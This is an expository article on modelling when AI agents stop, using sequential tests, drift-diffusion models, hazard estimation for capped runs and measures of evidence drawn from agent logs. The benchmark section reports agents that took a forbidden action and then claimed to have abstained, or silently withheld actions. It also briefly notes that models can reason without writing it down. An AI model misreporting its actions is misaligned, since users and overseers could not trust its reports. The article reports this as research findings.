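# Modeling When AI Agents Stop: Evidence Accumulation, Decision Bounds and Urgency

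## Evidence accumulation and the stopping of an agent

Evidence accumulation models describe mathematically how a decision-maker stops deliberating. The decision-maker receives noisy information piece by piece, adds it to a running total that tracks which option the evidence favors, and makes a choice once the total reaches a set level, called the bound. The idea began in statistics in the 1940s as a rule for testing hypotheses with as few observations as possible. Psychologists later used it to explain how quickly and accurately people choose. The same mathematics can describe when an AI agent stops working. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result, until it submits an answer, gives up or runs out of steps.

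Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, recorded a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to answer a question that required facts from two encyclopedia paragraphs. It had eight actions, and could use each one to search for an article, look up the next sentence containing a keyword, or finish by submitting an answer. The researchers had deliberately broken the source so that every result was a paragraph belonging to some other question. Haiku called each result irrelevant. At the sixth step it recalled, without help from the search tool, that Barlow (a name that mattered to the question) is in a band, but it kept searching until it ran out of actions and never answered. When the researchers repeated the question with a rule that forced an answer after five useless results in a row, Haiku answered correctly.

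The example's correct answer partly reflects selection, since the researchers showed the first question on which the unaided agent ran out of actions and the forced answer was correct. Overall, Haiku's memory was less reliable than the example suggests, but it still rarely stopped to answer on its own. On 284 questions, Haiku judged five results in a row useless. It got 114 of them right when forced to answer at that point, but answered only one when left alone. However, its instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

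At each step of such a run, the agent must choose between making another tool call and answering. A single useless result is weak grounds for abandoning a source, because a reworded query may succeed or the source may recover. But an agent that never abandons a source will use its whole budget on one that never recovers. A sensible rule has to weigh the results together, and the accumulation model describes precisely how to do that.

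### The agent loop and the harness

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns it into an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model instead returns a final message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

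Anthropic gives a small example in the documentation for its agent software. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures. It reads the relevant files, edits one and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its next response contains text and no tool call, which ends the loop.

Stopping is one of the model's possible outputs, and the model produces it by the same process as a search query or an edit. Most harnesses can also end a run themselves. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two turns would have cut the agent off before it made the edit. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent, which describes the harness as "purely mechanical" and leaves the decision to stop to the model, is therefore a little too simple as a general description. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes when execution may stop among the things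 a harness determines. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) goes further and counts software as a harness only if it supplies a loop, an interface to tools, management of what the model sees, and control mechanisms such as limits. A run that ends at a cap gives only a lower bound on when the agent would have stopped by itself.

The natural unit of time in these models is the step, which is one action by the agent and its result. Measuring time in seconds would mix the agent's decisions with the speed of the tools.

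### Wald's sequential test

The mathematics of stopping on accumulated evidence goes back to the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how a US Navy captain brought a statistical decision problem to Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then analysts at a government research group at Columbia University. The problem led Abraham Wald to invent sequential analysis, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In his sequential probability ratio test, the analyst decides after every observation whether to take another, rather than fixing the number beforehand as in an ordinary statistical test.

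Suppose the source behind Haiku's search tool is either dead or working. Each result is more probable in one case than in the other. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the result's probability if the source is dead by its probability if the source works. Zhang and colleagues assumed that their simulated agents judge a result useless with probability 0.99 if the source is dead and 0.45 if it works, since a working search can still return the wrong page. A useless result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.45, or 2.2, in favour of a dead source. A useful one has a ratio of 0.01/0.55, or about 0.018, which is strong evidence that the source works.

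If the results are independent of one another once the state of the source is given, the ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

L(n) = Σ log [ P(result i | dead) / P(result i | working) ], for i = 1 to n

Each useless result adds 0.79 to the total and each useful one subtracts 4.0. Summing them this way assumes that the results are independent. An agent that keeps rephrasing the same query probably violates this assumption, because ten versions of one bad query provide less information than ten different queries.

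The test stops when the likelihood ratio reaches an upper threshold A or a lower threshold B, both of which follow from the acceptable error rates. Here α is the probability of declaring a working source dead, and β is the probability of declaring a dead source working. Every sequence of results that ends at the upper threshold is at least A times as probable with a dead source as with a working one. A dead source produces such sequences with total probability 1 − β, and a working source with total probability α, so A can be at most (1 − β)/α. By the same argument at the lower threshold, B must be at least β/(1 − α). Wald set the thresholds equal to these limits. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, A is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and B is 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105, or 2.89 and −2.25 on the logarithmic scale.

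With a dead source, the ratio rises to 2.2, 4.8, 10.6 and 23.4 after successive useless results, so the test ends at the fourth and classifies the source as dead. If the first result had been useful, the ratio would have fallen to 0.018 and the test would have ended immediately, classifying the source as not dead.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, among all sequential tests with error rates at least as low, this kind of test needs the fewest observations on average. The result applies to the test's actual error rates, which Wald's formulas only approximate. In the example, the ratio jumps from 10.6 to 23.4, overshooting the threshold of 18. The true error rates, calculated from the possible sequences, are about 0.04 and 0.03 rather than the intended 0.05 and 0.10, so the test uses more observations than it needs to meet those targets. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential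 probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out that the approximate thresholds, which standard software relies on, guarantee neither the intended error rates nor the best use of the sample. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024) describes a common correction that moves each logarithmic threshold inward by a fixed amount, 0.583 for continuous data. Overshoot is worth considering for agents because a single result, such as a passing test suite, can provide a lot of evidence at once.

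Wald's test also assumes that the truth does not change while the observations come in, but a search tool can recover. For this reason, the forced-answer rule that Zhang and colleagues used counts only the current run of useless results and resets to zero after any other judgment. With the figures above, the two rules would behave similarly, because one useful result in Wald's test cancels about five useless ones. They would diverge if a useful result carried less weight.

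### The drift-diffusion model

Now let the observations come faster, with each one carrying less information. In the limit the sum of log likelihood ratios becomes a continuous random path, and Wald's test becomes the drift-diffusion model, as Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick (2018), in *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, derive. In the notation that most of the field uses, the path obeys

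dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the decision variable, the running total of evidence. The drift v is its average change per unit of time, and s sets the size of the noise. W is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk. Over a short time dt, it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance dt. The path of x starts at zero and ends in a decision when it first touches either bound, +a or −a. Without bounds, x would have mean vt and standard deviation s√t after time t. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so waiting improves the decision.

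Take the upper bound to be the correct one, so that v is positive. Two formulas then summarise what the model predicts:

Accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

The first formula converts the odds of being right into a probability. When the decision variable is at x, the log likelihood ratio is 2vx/s², so at the bound the odds of being right are exp(2va/s²) to one. The second formula follows from the first. The path gains v per unit of time on average, so its average final position equals v times the average duration. The path ends at +a when the decision is right and at −a when it is wrong, so its average final position is also a times (2 × accuracy − 1). Dividing this by v gives the formula for the average duration.

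Suppose v = 0.2 and s = 1, with time measured in steps. The evidence is then weak, and a single step taken alone points the right way only 58 per cent of the time. With the bound at a = 5, the model predicts an accuracy of 88 per cent and a mean of 19 steps. With the bound at a = 10, accuracy rises to 98 per cent and the mean to 48 steps. Doubling the bound therefore removes about ten errors in every hundred decisions and adds an average of 29 steps per decision. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off, which the model controls through the bound alone. Further increases in the bound improve accuracy less for the time they add. Raising it to a = 15 adds another 26 steps on average and removes fewer than two more errors in a hundred.

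As the drift approaches zero, accuracy falls to 50% and the mean decision time rises to a²/s². At a = 10 that is 100 steps, about twice as many as in the informative case. A decision-maker with a constant bound therefore spends longest on cases where the evidence favours neither side, which matters for agents in particular. Theorists have worked out when a bound should fall for this reason, and how fast.

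### What the model explains in people and monkeys

Psychologists value the drift-diffusion model because it explains both choices and response times with the same few parameters. In the model, weak evidence lowers the drift, which makes answers slower and less reliable. Pressure to hurry lowers the bound, so answers come faster but with more mistakes. The model also produces the typical distribution of response times, with many fairly quick answers and a long tail of slow ones. The early version predicted the same distribution for right and wrong answers, which experimenters rarely observed, according to the model's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In 1978 Roger Ratcliff let the drift vary from trial to trial, which allowed the model to account for errors that take longer than correct answers.

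Behaviour shows the choice and how long it took, but not the running total of evidence that led to it. Researchers looked for this total by recording from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of monkeys, a part of the parietal cortex that helps prepare eye movements. The monkeys watched flickering dots, judged which way some of them were moving, and reported the direction with an eye movement. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* (O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues, 2018) reviews the findings. The firing of these neurons predicted the choice, rose at a rate proportional to the strength of the motion, and reached a stereotyped level just before the monkey responded. This is close to what one would expect of a decision variable approaching a bound. Researchers still argue over whether single neurons or whole networks do the accumulating. The recordings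 were valuable despite this dispute because quite different mechanisms can produce the same choices and times, and O'Connell and colleagues stress that behaviour alone often cannot distinguish them.

Much of that argument concerns time. A collapsing bound falls as time passes, so less evidence is enough to stop later on. An urgency signal is a push toward stopping that grows with time and does not depend on the evidence. Both make late decisions easier to trigger. Researchers still dispute whether people and animals decide this way.

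### What would have to be true of an agent

In an evidence accumulation model, an agent that can either submit its work or abandon the attempt has two bounds, a done bound and a give-up bound, and the drift runs toward one or the other depending on how the task is going. Haiku could stop only by submitting an answer, so a model with one bound is enough. As Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Knowing When to Move*, a model with two bounds predicts which response occurs and when, while a model with one bound predicts only the timing.

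An agent's actions also change the situation it is judging, unlike those of a monkey watching dots. In Anthropic's example, the agent made the tests pass by editing the file. The drift in such a run reflects progress as well as information, and it can change abruptly. The model can still be used in these conditions. Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to people braking, merging and crossing roads in traffic while the scene changes around them, and nearly all of these let the drift vary within a single decision. The models account for a range of this behaviour, but they do not consistently outperform other kinds of model.

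The accumulation model can describe an agent's actual mechanism only if the agent keeps a running total of evidence across many steps. It is less obvious where this total could be held in an agent than in a brain. Bolin explains that in Codex, each request to the language model stands on its own, and the harness sends the whole conversation again each time. Any total must therefore either appear in that text or be worked out again from it at every step. When the conversation grows too long for the language model to take in, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and the total loses any evidence that the shorter version omits. The closest equivalent in psychology is leaky accumulation, in which old evidence decays.

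An agent that stops whenever its latest result looks good enough, regardless of earlier results, can easily appear to be accumulating evidence. The agent that repaired the tests could have worked this way, since one clean test run is almost enough evidence on its own. Accumulation explains more than this simpler rule only when single results are ambiguous and the history matters.

The agent must also have a bound, a level of the total at which it switches from continuing to stopping. The switch is unlikely to be perfectly sharp, because language models usually draw their outputs at random from a range of candidates. It would be enough for stopping to go from rare to nearly certain as the total rises through a narrow range, regardless of which sequence of results produced that total.

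Finally, reaching the bound must cause the stop. This is the most demanding condition, and Haiku's run already shows how it can fail. Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents. Wherever they recorded an agent's judgments of a failing source, the agent called the results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, so the agents read the evidence correctly. Yet after five consecutive judgments of this kind, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7 per cent of questions. If those agents had been adding up their judgments toward a reachable bound, they would have stopped far more often. Under the forced-answer rule, five useless judgments did cause a stop, because the harness then withdrew every action except submitting an answer. The harness kept the count and set the bound, while the language model supplied the judgments.

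## Defining what counts as a stop

Fitting a stopping model requires knowing how many steps each run lasted and why it ended. Agent logs nearly always record the number of steps but often leave the reason unclear. Many runs end for reasons that have little to do with the agent's choice, as when Haiku ran out of actions.

### How runs end

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, uses a fixed rule on the log to assign every run exactly one reason for ending. The agent may have called the tool that submits its work, reached a limit, repeated itself until a detector ended the run, or produced a tool call that the server could not read. The benchmark groups server and software faults separately and reruns those cases once. The table below adapts this scheme for a stopping model.

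| How the run ends | What ended it | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Submits an answer | The agent's decision | Done |
| Gives up or abstains | The agent's decision | Give-up |
| Asks the user | The agent's decision | Its own ending, or a pause if the run resumes |
| Reaches a fixed cap on steps, tokens or time | The harness | Cut off at that point |
| Triggers a detector for repetition or failure | The harness, reacting to the agent | Its own ending |
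| Produces output the harness cannot execute | An error by the agent | Its own ending |
| Meets the environment's test for completion | The environment | Its own ending |
| Crashes | A server or software fault | Rerun, or cut off if the fault is unrelated to the agent's behaviour |

Only submitting, giving up and asking are decisions by the model, and harnesses recognise them differently. In Codex, a message without a tool call ends the run normally. In *AGIBenchmark*, the same message ends the run as incomplete, because the agent should have called the submission tool. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents repair tasks in deliberately broken environments, and classed a run as cut off by the harness after three such messages in a row. Comparing agents across harnesses therefore requires reading the messages and recoding them.

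A log can contain an answer that the agent never submitted. *SWE-smith* (2025) explains that SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, tries to extract the agent's changes even when a step or cost limit ended the run. Agents can also keep working after they give their final answer, and *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category for this behavior. The first final answer is probably the better event to record for a model of deliberation, while the end of the run matters for its cost.

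The environment can also end a run before the agent does. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotics benchmark, ran each agent 450 times in its standard setting. Gemini-4-Argon ended 409 of its runs itself. GPT-6 Astra ended 223, and the environment ended another 175 by recording completion. Astra may have been about to stop in many of those 175, so counting only its own stops may understate how often it would have stopped once the task was done.

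Stops at the last permitted decision need a separate label. In *WorldLeague* (2026), agents declared themselves finished in 279 runs, and in 41 of those they did so at the last decision the budget allowed. If an agent knows the limit, the deadline may influence such a declaration more than the state of the work does.

### Why giving up needs its own category

Suppose an agent discovers halfway through a task that the user's instructions contradict each other. It should stop and explain the problem, but a log that recorded only submissions would show a run that never finished. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases, with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In one version of each task, the agent should carry out the request. The other version has a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools, so the agent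 should refuse or ask for clarification. The change might remove a necessary detail, make a tool fail or make two records conflict.

An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25 per cent on average. For tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, the researchers checked the log for the critical action and had a language model judge whether the agent's closing message was an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. For tasks that involved only providing information, they relied on the model's judgment alone. Stopping silently did not count as abstaining.

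The average score across 17 models was 45.7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied for first place, at 59.5 and 59.4 per cent. Gemini passed 90.5 per cent of the tasks that called for action and 65.4 per cent of those that called for abstention, while Opus passed 76.5 and 79.0 per cent. Within a model, passing one version of a pair was almost unrelated to passing the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. This suggests that a stopping model fitted only to submissions would poorly predict when the same agent gives up.

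The benchmark also shows why an analyst must check both what agents do and what they tell the user. When they should have abstained, agents did so explicitly in 59.9 per cent of runs and took the action in 19.7 per cent. In 17.8 per cent they withheld the action without telling the user, which a check of actions alone would count as abstaining. In another 2.6 per cent they took the action and then claimed to have abstained, which would mislead anyone who read only the closing message.

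Liu and colleagues measured something broader than what the accumulation model calls giving up. In 166 of the pairs, the agent can detect the problem from the instruction or the list of tools before it starts work, so it doesn't need to accumulate evidence. In the other 97, it has to use its tools to find the problem. In 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after seeing the problem in a tool's result. The benchmark counts refusals and questions together, and its results do not include how many steps an agent took to stop once the problem was visible.

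How often agents give up also depends on whether they have a clear way to do so. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing a blocked task to a human, along with instructions for using it, the share of runs that exhausted their 80 steps fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. Without a clear way to hand a task back, some agents that would have given up apparently continue until they reach the step limit.

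When an agent uses the same tool to submit an answer and to give up, someone has to interpret its final message to tell which it did. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) used a language model to sort endings into give-ups, uncertain answers, confident answers and no answer. The model's labels matched those of human experts in 98.7 per cent of 300 runs. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reduces the need for interpretation by requiring the agent to end a run by reporting a status and a justification.

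### Capped runs and the hazard of stopping

When a run reaches its cap, the agent's own stopping time is unknown, because the agent would have stopped later, if at all. Statisticians call such a run right-censored. This doesn't settle whether the run should count as a failure, and benchmarks handle it differently. *SaltBench* (2026) records a run that exceeds its token budget as halted and leaves it unresolved, whereas *AGIBenchmark* scores whatever state the agent left behind.

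Suppose an agent does 100 runs with a cap of 20 steps. It submits in 40 runs, after 8 steps on average, and gives up in 10, after 12 steps on average. The other 50 runs reach the cap. The runs that the agent ends itself last 8.8 steps on average, but this figure leaves out the 50 runs in which it persists longest.

The hazard makes use of those runs too. It is the probability that the agent stops at a step, given that the run has got that far. To estimate it, divide the number of stops by the number of steps at which the agent could have stopped:

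Steps at risk = 40 × 8 + 10 × 12 + 50 × 20 = 1,440

Hazard = 50 / 1,440 ≈ 0.035 per step

If the hazard is the same at every step, the agent stops on average once per 28.8 steps, more than three times the naive figure. The formula follows from maximum likelihood. If the constant hazard is h, a run that stops at step n has probability (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹h, and a capped run has probability (1 − h)²⁰. The product of these probabilities over the 100 runs is h⁵⁰(1 − h)¹³⁹⁰, which is largest when h = 50/1,440.

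No run in the example lasted more than 20 steps, so the figure of 28.8 is an extrapolation. The average length within the cap is 14.4 steps (1,440/100), which requires no assumption about what would have happened after step 20. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this kind of average for agents that could end a 20-step episode early by making a claim.

A collapsing bound generally implies a hazard that changes over time, so the constant estimate is only a starting point. With enough runs, one can estimate the hazard at each step by dividing the stops at that step by the number of runs still going. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* does this with a logistic regression:

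log [ hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t)) ] = αₜ + Xᵢβ

Here hᵢ(t) is the hazard of run i at step t, and αₜ is the baseline for step t. Xᵢ describes the run, including which model and experimental condition it used, and β measures the effect of those features. A test of evidence accumulation would add a term for the evidence the agent had seen by each step.

Pooling runs from different agents can make the hazard appear to fall over time even when each agent's hazard is constant. Suppose half the runs come from an agent with a hazard of 0.2 and half from one with a hazard of 0.02. The pooled hazard starts at 0.11 and falls to 0.04 after ten steps, because most of the first agent's runs have ended by then.

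Submitting and giving up are competing endings, because whichever happens first prevents the other. Over the same 1,440 steps, the hazard is 40/1,440, or 0.028, for submitting and 10/1,440, or 0.007, for giving up. Calculating the chance of submitting from the submission hazard alone overstates it, because the calculation assumes that agents never give up. The result is 43 per cent by step 20, although only 40 of the 100 runs ended in submission. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points to the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which finds the probability of each ending without assuming a particular shape for the hazards. It adds that evaluations seldom record the data the estimator requires.

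If both hazards were constant, submissions and give-ups would occur after the same number of steps on average, about 9.3. In the example, submissions occur after 8 steps on average and give-ups after 12. Giving up may therefore become more likely relative to submitting as a run goes on, but ten give-ups are too few to establish this.

These estimates assume that the cutoff is unrelated to when the agent would have stopped. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) set out a similar condition for forecasting whether agents will succeed in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. A step limit fixed in advance can satisfy this condition, but a monitor that ends runs because they seem to be failing cannot. They also excluded runs that ended in malformed output, since such output is itself a sign of trouble. Of 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, 192 ended in malformed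 output, 145 reached the step limit and 163 finished cleanly.

Repetition detectors cause a similar problem. *WorldBench* (2026) stops an agent after five identical actions in a row. Many of these agents would probably have kept repeating themselves, so treating the cutoff as ordinary censoring removes persistent runs from those still at risk of stopping and makes the estimated hazard too high.

Even a fixed cap can affect the data if the agent knows about it. When Zhang and colleagues told agents their budget and then doubled it from 8 to 16 actions, the agents typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth when a source was failing. The announced cap had changed the hazard, so data from runs with different announced caps should not go into a single estimate.

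The amount of censoring depends on the benchmark. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, found that agents ended 66 per cent of runs themselves on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, allowed 90 minutes, and 79 per cent of the runs that failed to solve their task were still going when time ran out. The 79 per cent figure cannot be converted into a hazard because it leaves out the successful runs.

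### Steps, tokens and wall-clock time

The number of steps shows how many opportunities the agent had to stop, but steps vary in size, and *CheckerBench* (2026) notes that agents sometimes batch several tool operations together. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, Grok 4.20 averaged 331 turns in 69.5 minutes and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 148 turns in 85 minutes. Grok was therefore more than twice as persistent as Gemini when measured by turns, but less persistent when measured by time. Step counts are misleading for comparing agents or harnesses whose steps contain different amounts of work.

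Tokens are a better axis if the length of the transcript influences stopping. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), agents wrote game-playing programs without a budget. Agents that never saw evidence that they had solved the task tended to stop after a model-dependent amount of new input, from about 102,000 tokens for Haiku 4.5 to 1.3 million for GPT-5.6-sol. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the median amount differed between games by at most a factor of 1.15, although individual sessions varied much more.

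Token counts mislead when they include text the harness resends at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole conversation, the model has processed 55,000 input tokens after 10 steps and 210,000 after 20, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the count.

Wall-clock time is the right axis when the cap is in hours or when somebody is waiting for the result. It is an unreliable measure of the agent's persistence because it also depends on the speed of the tools and, as *AlphaDiana* (2026) points out, on delays in serving the model and operating the harness. The same nominal budget can also mean different things. In *γ-Scape* (2026), a simulated world for robots, some systems receive their time budget as a number of control actions, while another has a limit on execution time and a maximum of 20 model turns.

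The agent may also be unaware of the time. Zheng and colleagues found that agents checked the clock in only 10.1 per cent of AutoLab runs. A time cap also cuts runs off at different step counts. If harder problems make steps slower, runs on those problems are censored after fewer steps, which can bias an analysis by step count. Logging steps, tokens and time together lets researchers check for this.

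An agent may also write out its reasoning before each action, and the end of that reasoning is different from the end of the run. In a 30-step run, an agent may finish reasoning 30 times and end the run once. *The Halt Vector* (2026) studies when a model should stop reasoning within a single response. On one set of harder math problems, the model appeared confident in its answer after about 1,570 tokens. A statistical model fitted to the lengths of such reasoning traces would describe how long the agent thinks before acting, but might provide no information about when it abandons a task.

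### Candidate structures for the model

The simplest candidate model has only a done bound, which was enough for Haiku's search task. Adding a give-up bound allows two endings with a single running total. A passing test moves the total toward the done bound and away from the give-up bound, and a failing test does the opposite. Using a single total is reasonable if every sign of progress is also evidence that the task can be finished.

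In a race model, each way of ending a run, such as submitting or giving up, has its own evidence total, and the run ends when one total reaches its bound. Suppose an agent has fixed nine of ten failing tests and finds that the tenth needs a package it cannot install. With a single total, the progress and the obstacle partly cancel out, so the agent keeps going. In a race, both totals are high, so the agent should soon submit or give up. Mixed evidence should therefore prolong runs in a single-total model and shorten them in a race model.

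Huang and Xiao fitted a different kind of race, in which a session ended either some time after the agent had seen evidence of success or when it had used a typical amount of text. For seven of the ten models they fitted, the race predicted held-out stops better than the amount of text alone did, although they devised it after seeing the data. A race can also include asking the user as a third ending by adding another total, whereas a single total with two bounds has no obvious place for one.

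## Choosing and measuring the evidence

Whichever structure an analyst picks, the model requires a number at each step for how far the latest result moved the agent toward stopping. Agent logs contain searches, edits, test results and some written reasoning, but no such number. The analyst has to derive it from the logs, and the method used largely determines what the fitted model can show.

Suppose Haiku's fourth search returns a paragraph about the wrong band. To measure this evidence, an analyst could ask Haiku whether the paragraph helped, check whether Haiku's next thought mentions it, ask Haiku how likely it is to succeed, or make Haiku answer immediately. With an open model, the analyst could also train a classifier on the model's internal activity. Or separate software could grade the paragraph without input from the agent.

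A measure of evidence should pass three checks before it is used in a stopping model. First, it should predict success, so that answers submitted at a high accumulated total are right more often than answers submitted at a low one. Second, it should change when someone alters the evidence but not when they alter something irrelevant. Third, taking the measurement should not affect the run. Analysts should not also select measures by how well they predict when the agent stops, because trying twenty measures and keeping the best predictor will produce a good fit whether or not the agent accumulates anything.

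### Asking the agent

An agent reads any question left in its conversation before it takes its next action. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having their software copy the conversation before every action except the first, ask on the copy whether the last result had been useful, record the one-word reply and discard the copy. For most of the agents that they let stop on their own, they asked the question afterwards, using recorded runs.

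Another of their conditions shows why the precaution matters. The software wrote each judgment and the running count of useless results into the conversation, and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. Average success for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 19 to 36 per cent. Some of the change may have come from the instruction rather than the judgments. Either way, those runs don't show how the agent behaves without the measurement.

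Using scratch-copy judgments means assuming that the reply reflects information the agent would use anyway, but asking for a judgment could prompt an assessment the agent would never have made. The replies did at least respond to the evidence. When a working search first returned a paragraph needed to answer the question, four of the five models with tabulated replies called it useful 77 to 98 per cent of the time. The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57 per cent of the time.

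Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search, failed this check. It called every result from a dead source useless, but it also called 89 per cent of results from a working source useless. A verdict of "useless" from Search-R1 therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.00/0.89, or 1.12. In the earlier example, Wald's test would need 25 such verdicts in a row to declare the source dead, rather than four.

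An analyst can also ask the agent for its probability of success, p. The log odds, log [p/(1 − p)], are on the same scale as Wald's running total, so the change from one step to the next measures the evidence in the new result. A rise from 50 to 75 per cent, for instance, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the agent succeeds in about three quarters of the cases where it says 75 per cent.

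Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking three models, on a scratch copy, to estimate their probability of succeeding if they continued and if they answered immediately. The rest of the recorded run supplied the true result of continuing. To get the result of answering immediately, the researchers replayed the same history and told the agent to answer. On a dead source, Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated it. A bound at 90 per cent reported confidence would therefore represent a different amount of evidence in each model. The question also told the agents that tool calls remained but not how many, so they could not fit their estimates to the budget. Analysts could correct a consistent bias by recalibrating against outcomes, but only if they had run the same kind of replay.

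### Reading the written reasoning

Agents often comment on a result in their next thought. Reading that comment requires nothing extra from the agent and cannot disturb the run, but someone still has to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues had two language models label nearly 1,700 of Qwen3-8B's thoughts, and the two agreed closely on where Qwen3-8B had called a result useless. By these labels, Qwen3-8B recognized 94 per cent of useless results and 98 per cent of those that were at least partly useful. Across four open models, the stated judgments matched the scratch-copy judgments at 87 to 96 per cent of decision points, which is some reassurance that the scratch-copy question does not create the judgments it is meant to measure.

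Unstated judgments are a bigger problem than misstated ones. With a dead source, the scratch copy recorded five "useless" judgments in a row from Qwen2.5-7B on 122 questions, but the model stated five in a row on only 15. An analyst who scored unstated judgments as zero would conclude that the agent had seen far less evidence than it had. The problem may grow, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that pretraining made better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down.

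Forcing an answer at checkpoints shows which answer the model currently favors, whether or not it has stated one. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn, appended the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and recorded what the model produced. They also recorded the answer it gave with no reasoning. The method assumes that an interrupted model gives the answer it was already leaning toward.

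The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with numerical answers, writing a search query, and choosing a tool. Answers often changed for a sentence or two and then reverted. To filter out these brief changes, Datta and colleagues accepted a new answer only after it had lasted for several sentences. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B after this smoothing, along with the number of switches before it.

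| Task | Queries whose answer never changed | Switches per query, raw | Switches per query, smoothed | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 867 |
| Numerical answer | 24% | 7.2 | 1.6 | 1,193 |
| Search query | 63% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 107 |
| Tool choice | 99% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 856 |

On average across the tasks, the answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change, or about 550 without smoothing. The results differed greatly between tasks. Reasoning almost never changed the choice of tool, but it changed the answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. On three much harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, 32 to 67 per cent of the reasoning still came after the last change.

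It is tempting to conclude that reasoning after the last switch is explanation rather than deliberation, as the study's title suggests. But an ideal accumulator also settles on its final answer well before it stops. In the drift-diffusion model, the sign of the decision variable shows which of two answers is ahead. The last change of answer is the path's last visit to zero, after which it travels to a bound without returning. Restricting attention to paths that don't return raises the drift at position x from v to v coth(vx/s²), and the average time such a path takes to reach the bound is

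Mean time after the last switch = (a/v) coth(va/s²) − s²/v²

With the earlier values of v = 0.2, s = 1 and a = 10, an average of 27 of the 48 steps, or 56 per cent, come after the last switch. With a = 5, the figure is 8 of 19 steps, or 41 per cent. The accumulator needs all of these steps because its evidence is evenly balanced at the last switch and must still reach a bound before it stops. A long stretch of reasoning after the last switch is therefore not evidence against accumulation.

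The tool-choice results fit an accumulator less well. If the model chooses the same tool before writing anything and after hundreds of tokens, it mostly made the decision while reading the question. The later text might still raise its confidence or have no effect. Tracking the probability of the leading answer, not just which answer leads, would help distinguish these cases. Until this has been done for a given task, analysts should not use the length of the written reasoning as a measure of accumulated evidence.

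These checkpoints all fall within a single response. In an agent, the natural checkpoint is after each tool result, which is where Zhang and colleagues made their agents answer. Doing this at every step of a long run takes a lot of computation, and it is a better measure of whether the agent is ready to submit than of whether it should give up.

### Reading hidden states

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at each of its layers as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier to predict properties of a run from these states. Datta and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the model's current answer matched its own final answer. Using this prediction to decide when to halt Qwen3-4B's reasoning saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by under 2 per cent. A single classifier trained on all four tasks did about as well as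 separate ones. These results show that hidden states carry information about whether the answer will change, but not that the model itself uses that information to stop. The classifier can also signal a stop at a wrong answer, because it was trained to predict whether an answer is final, not whether it is correct.

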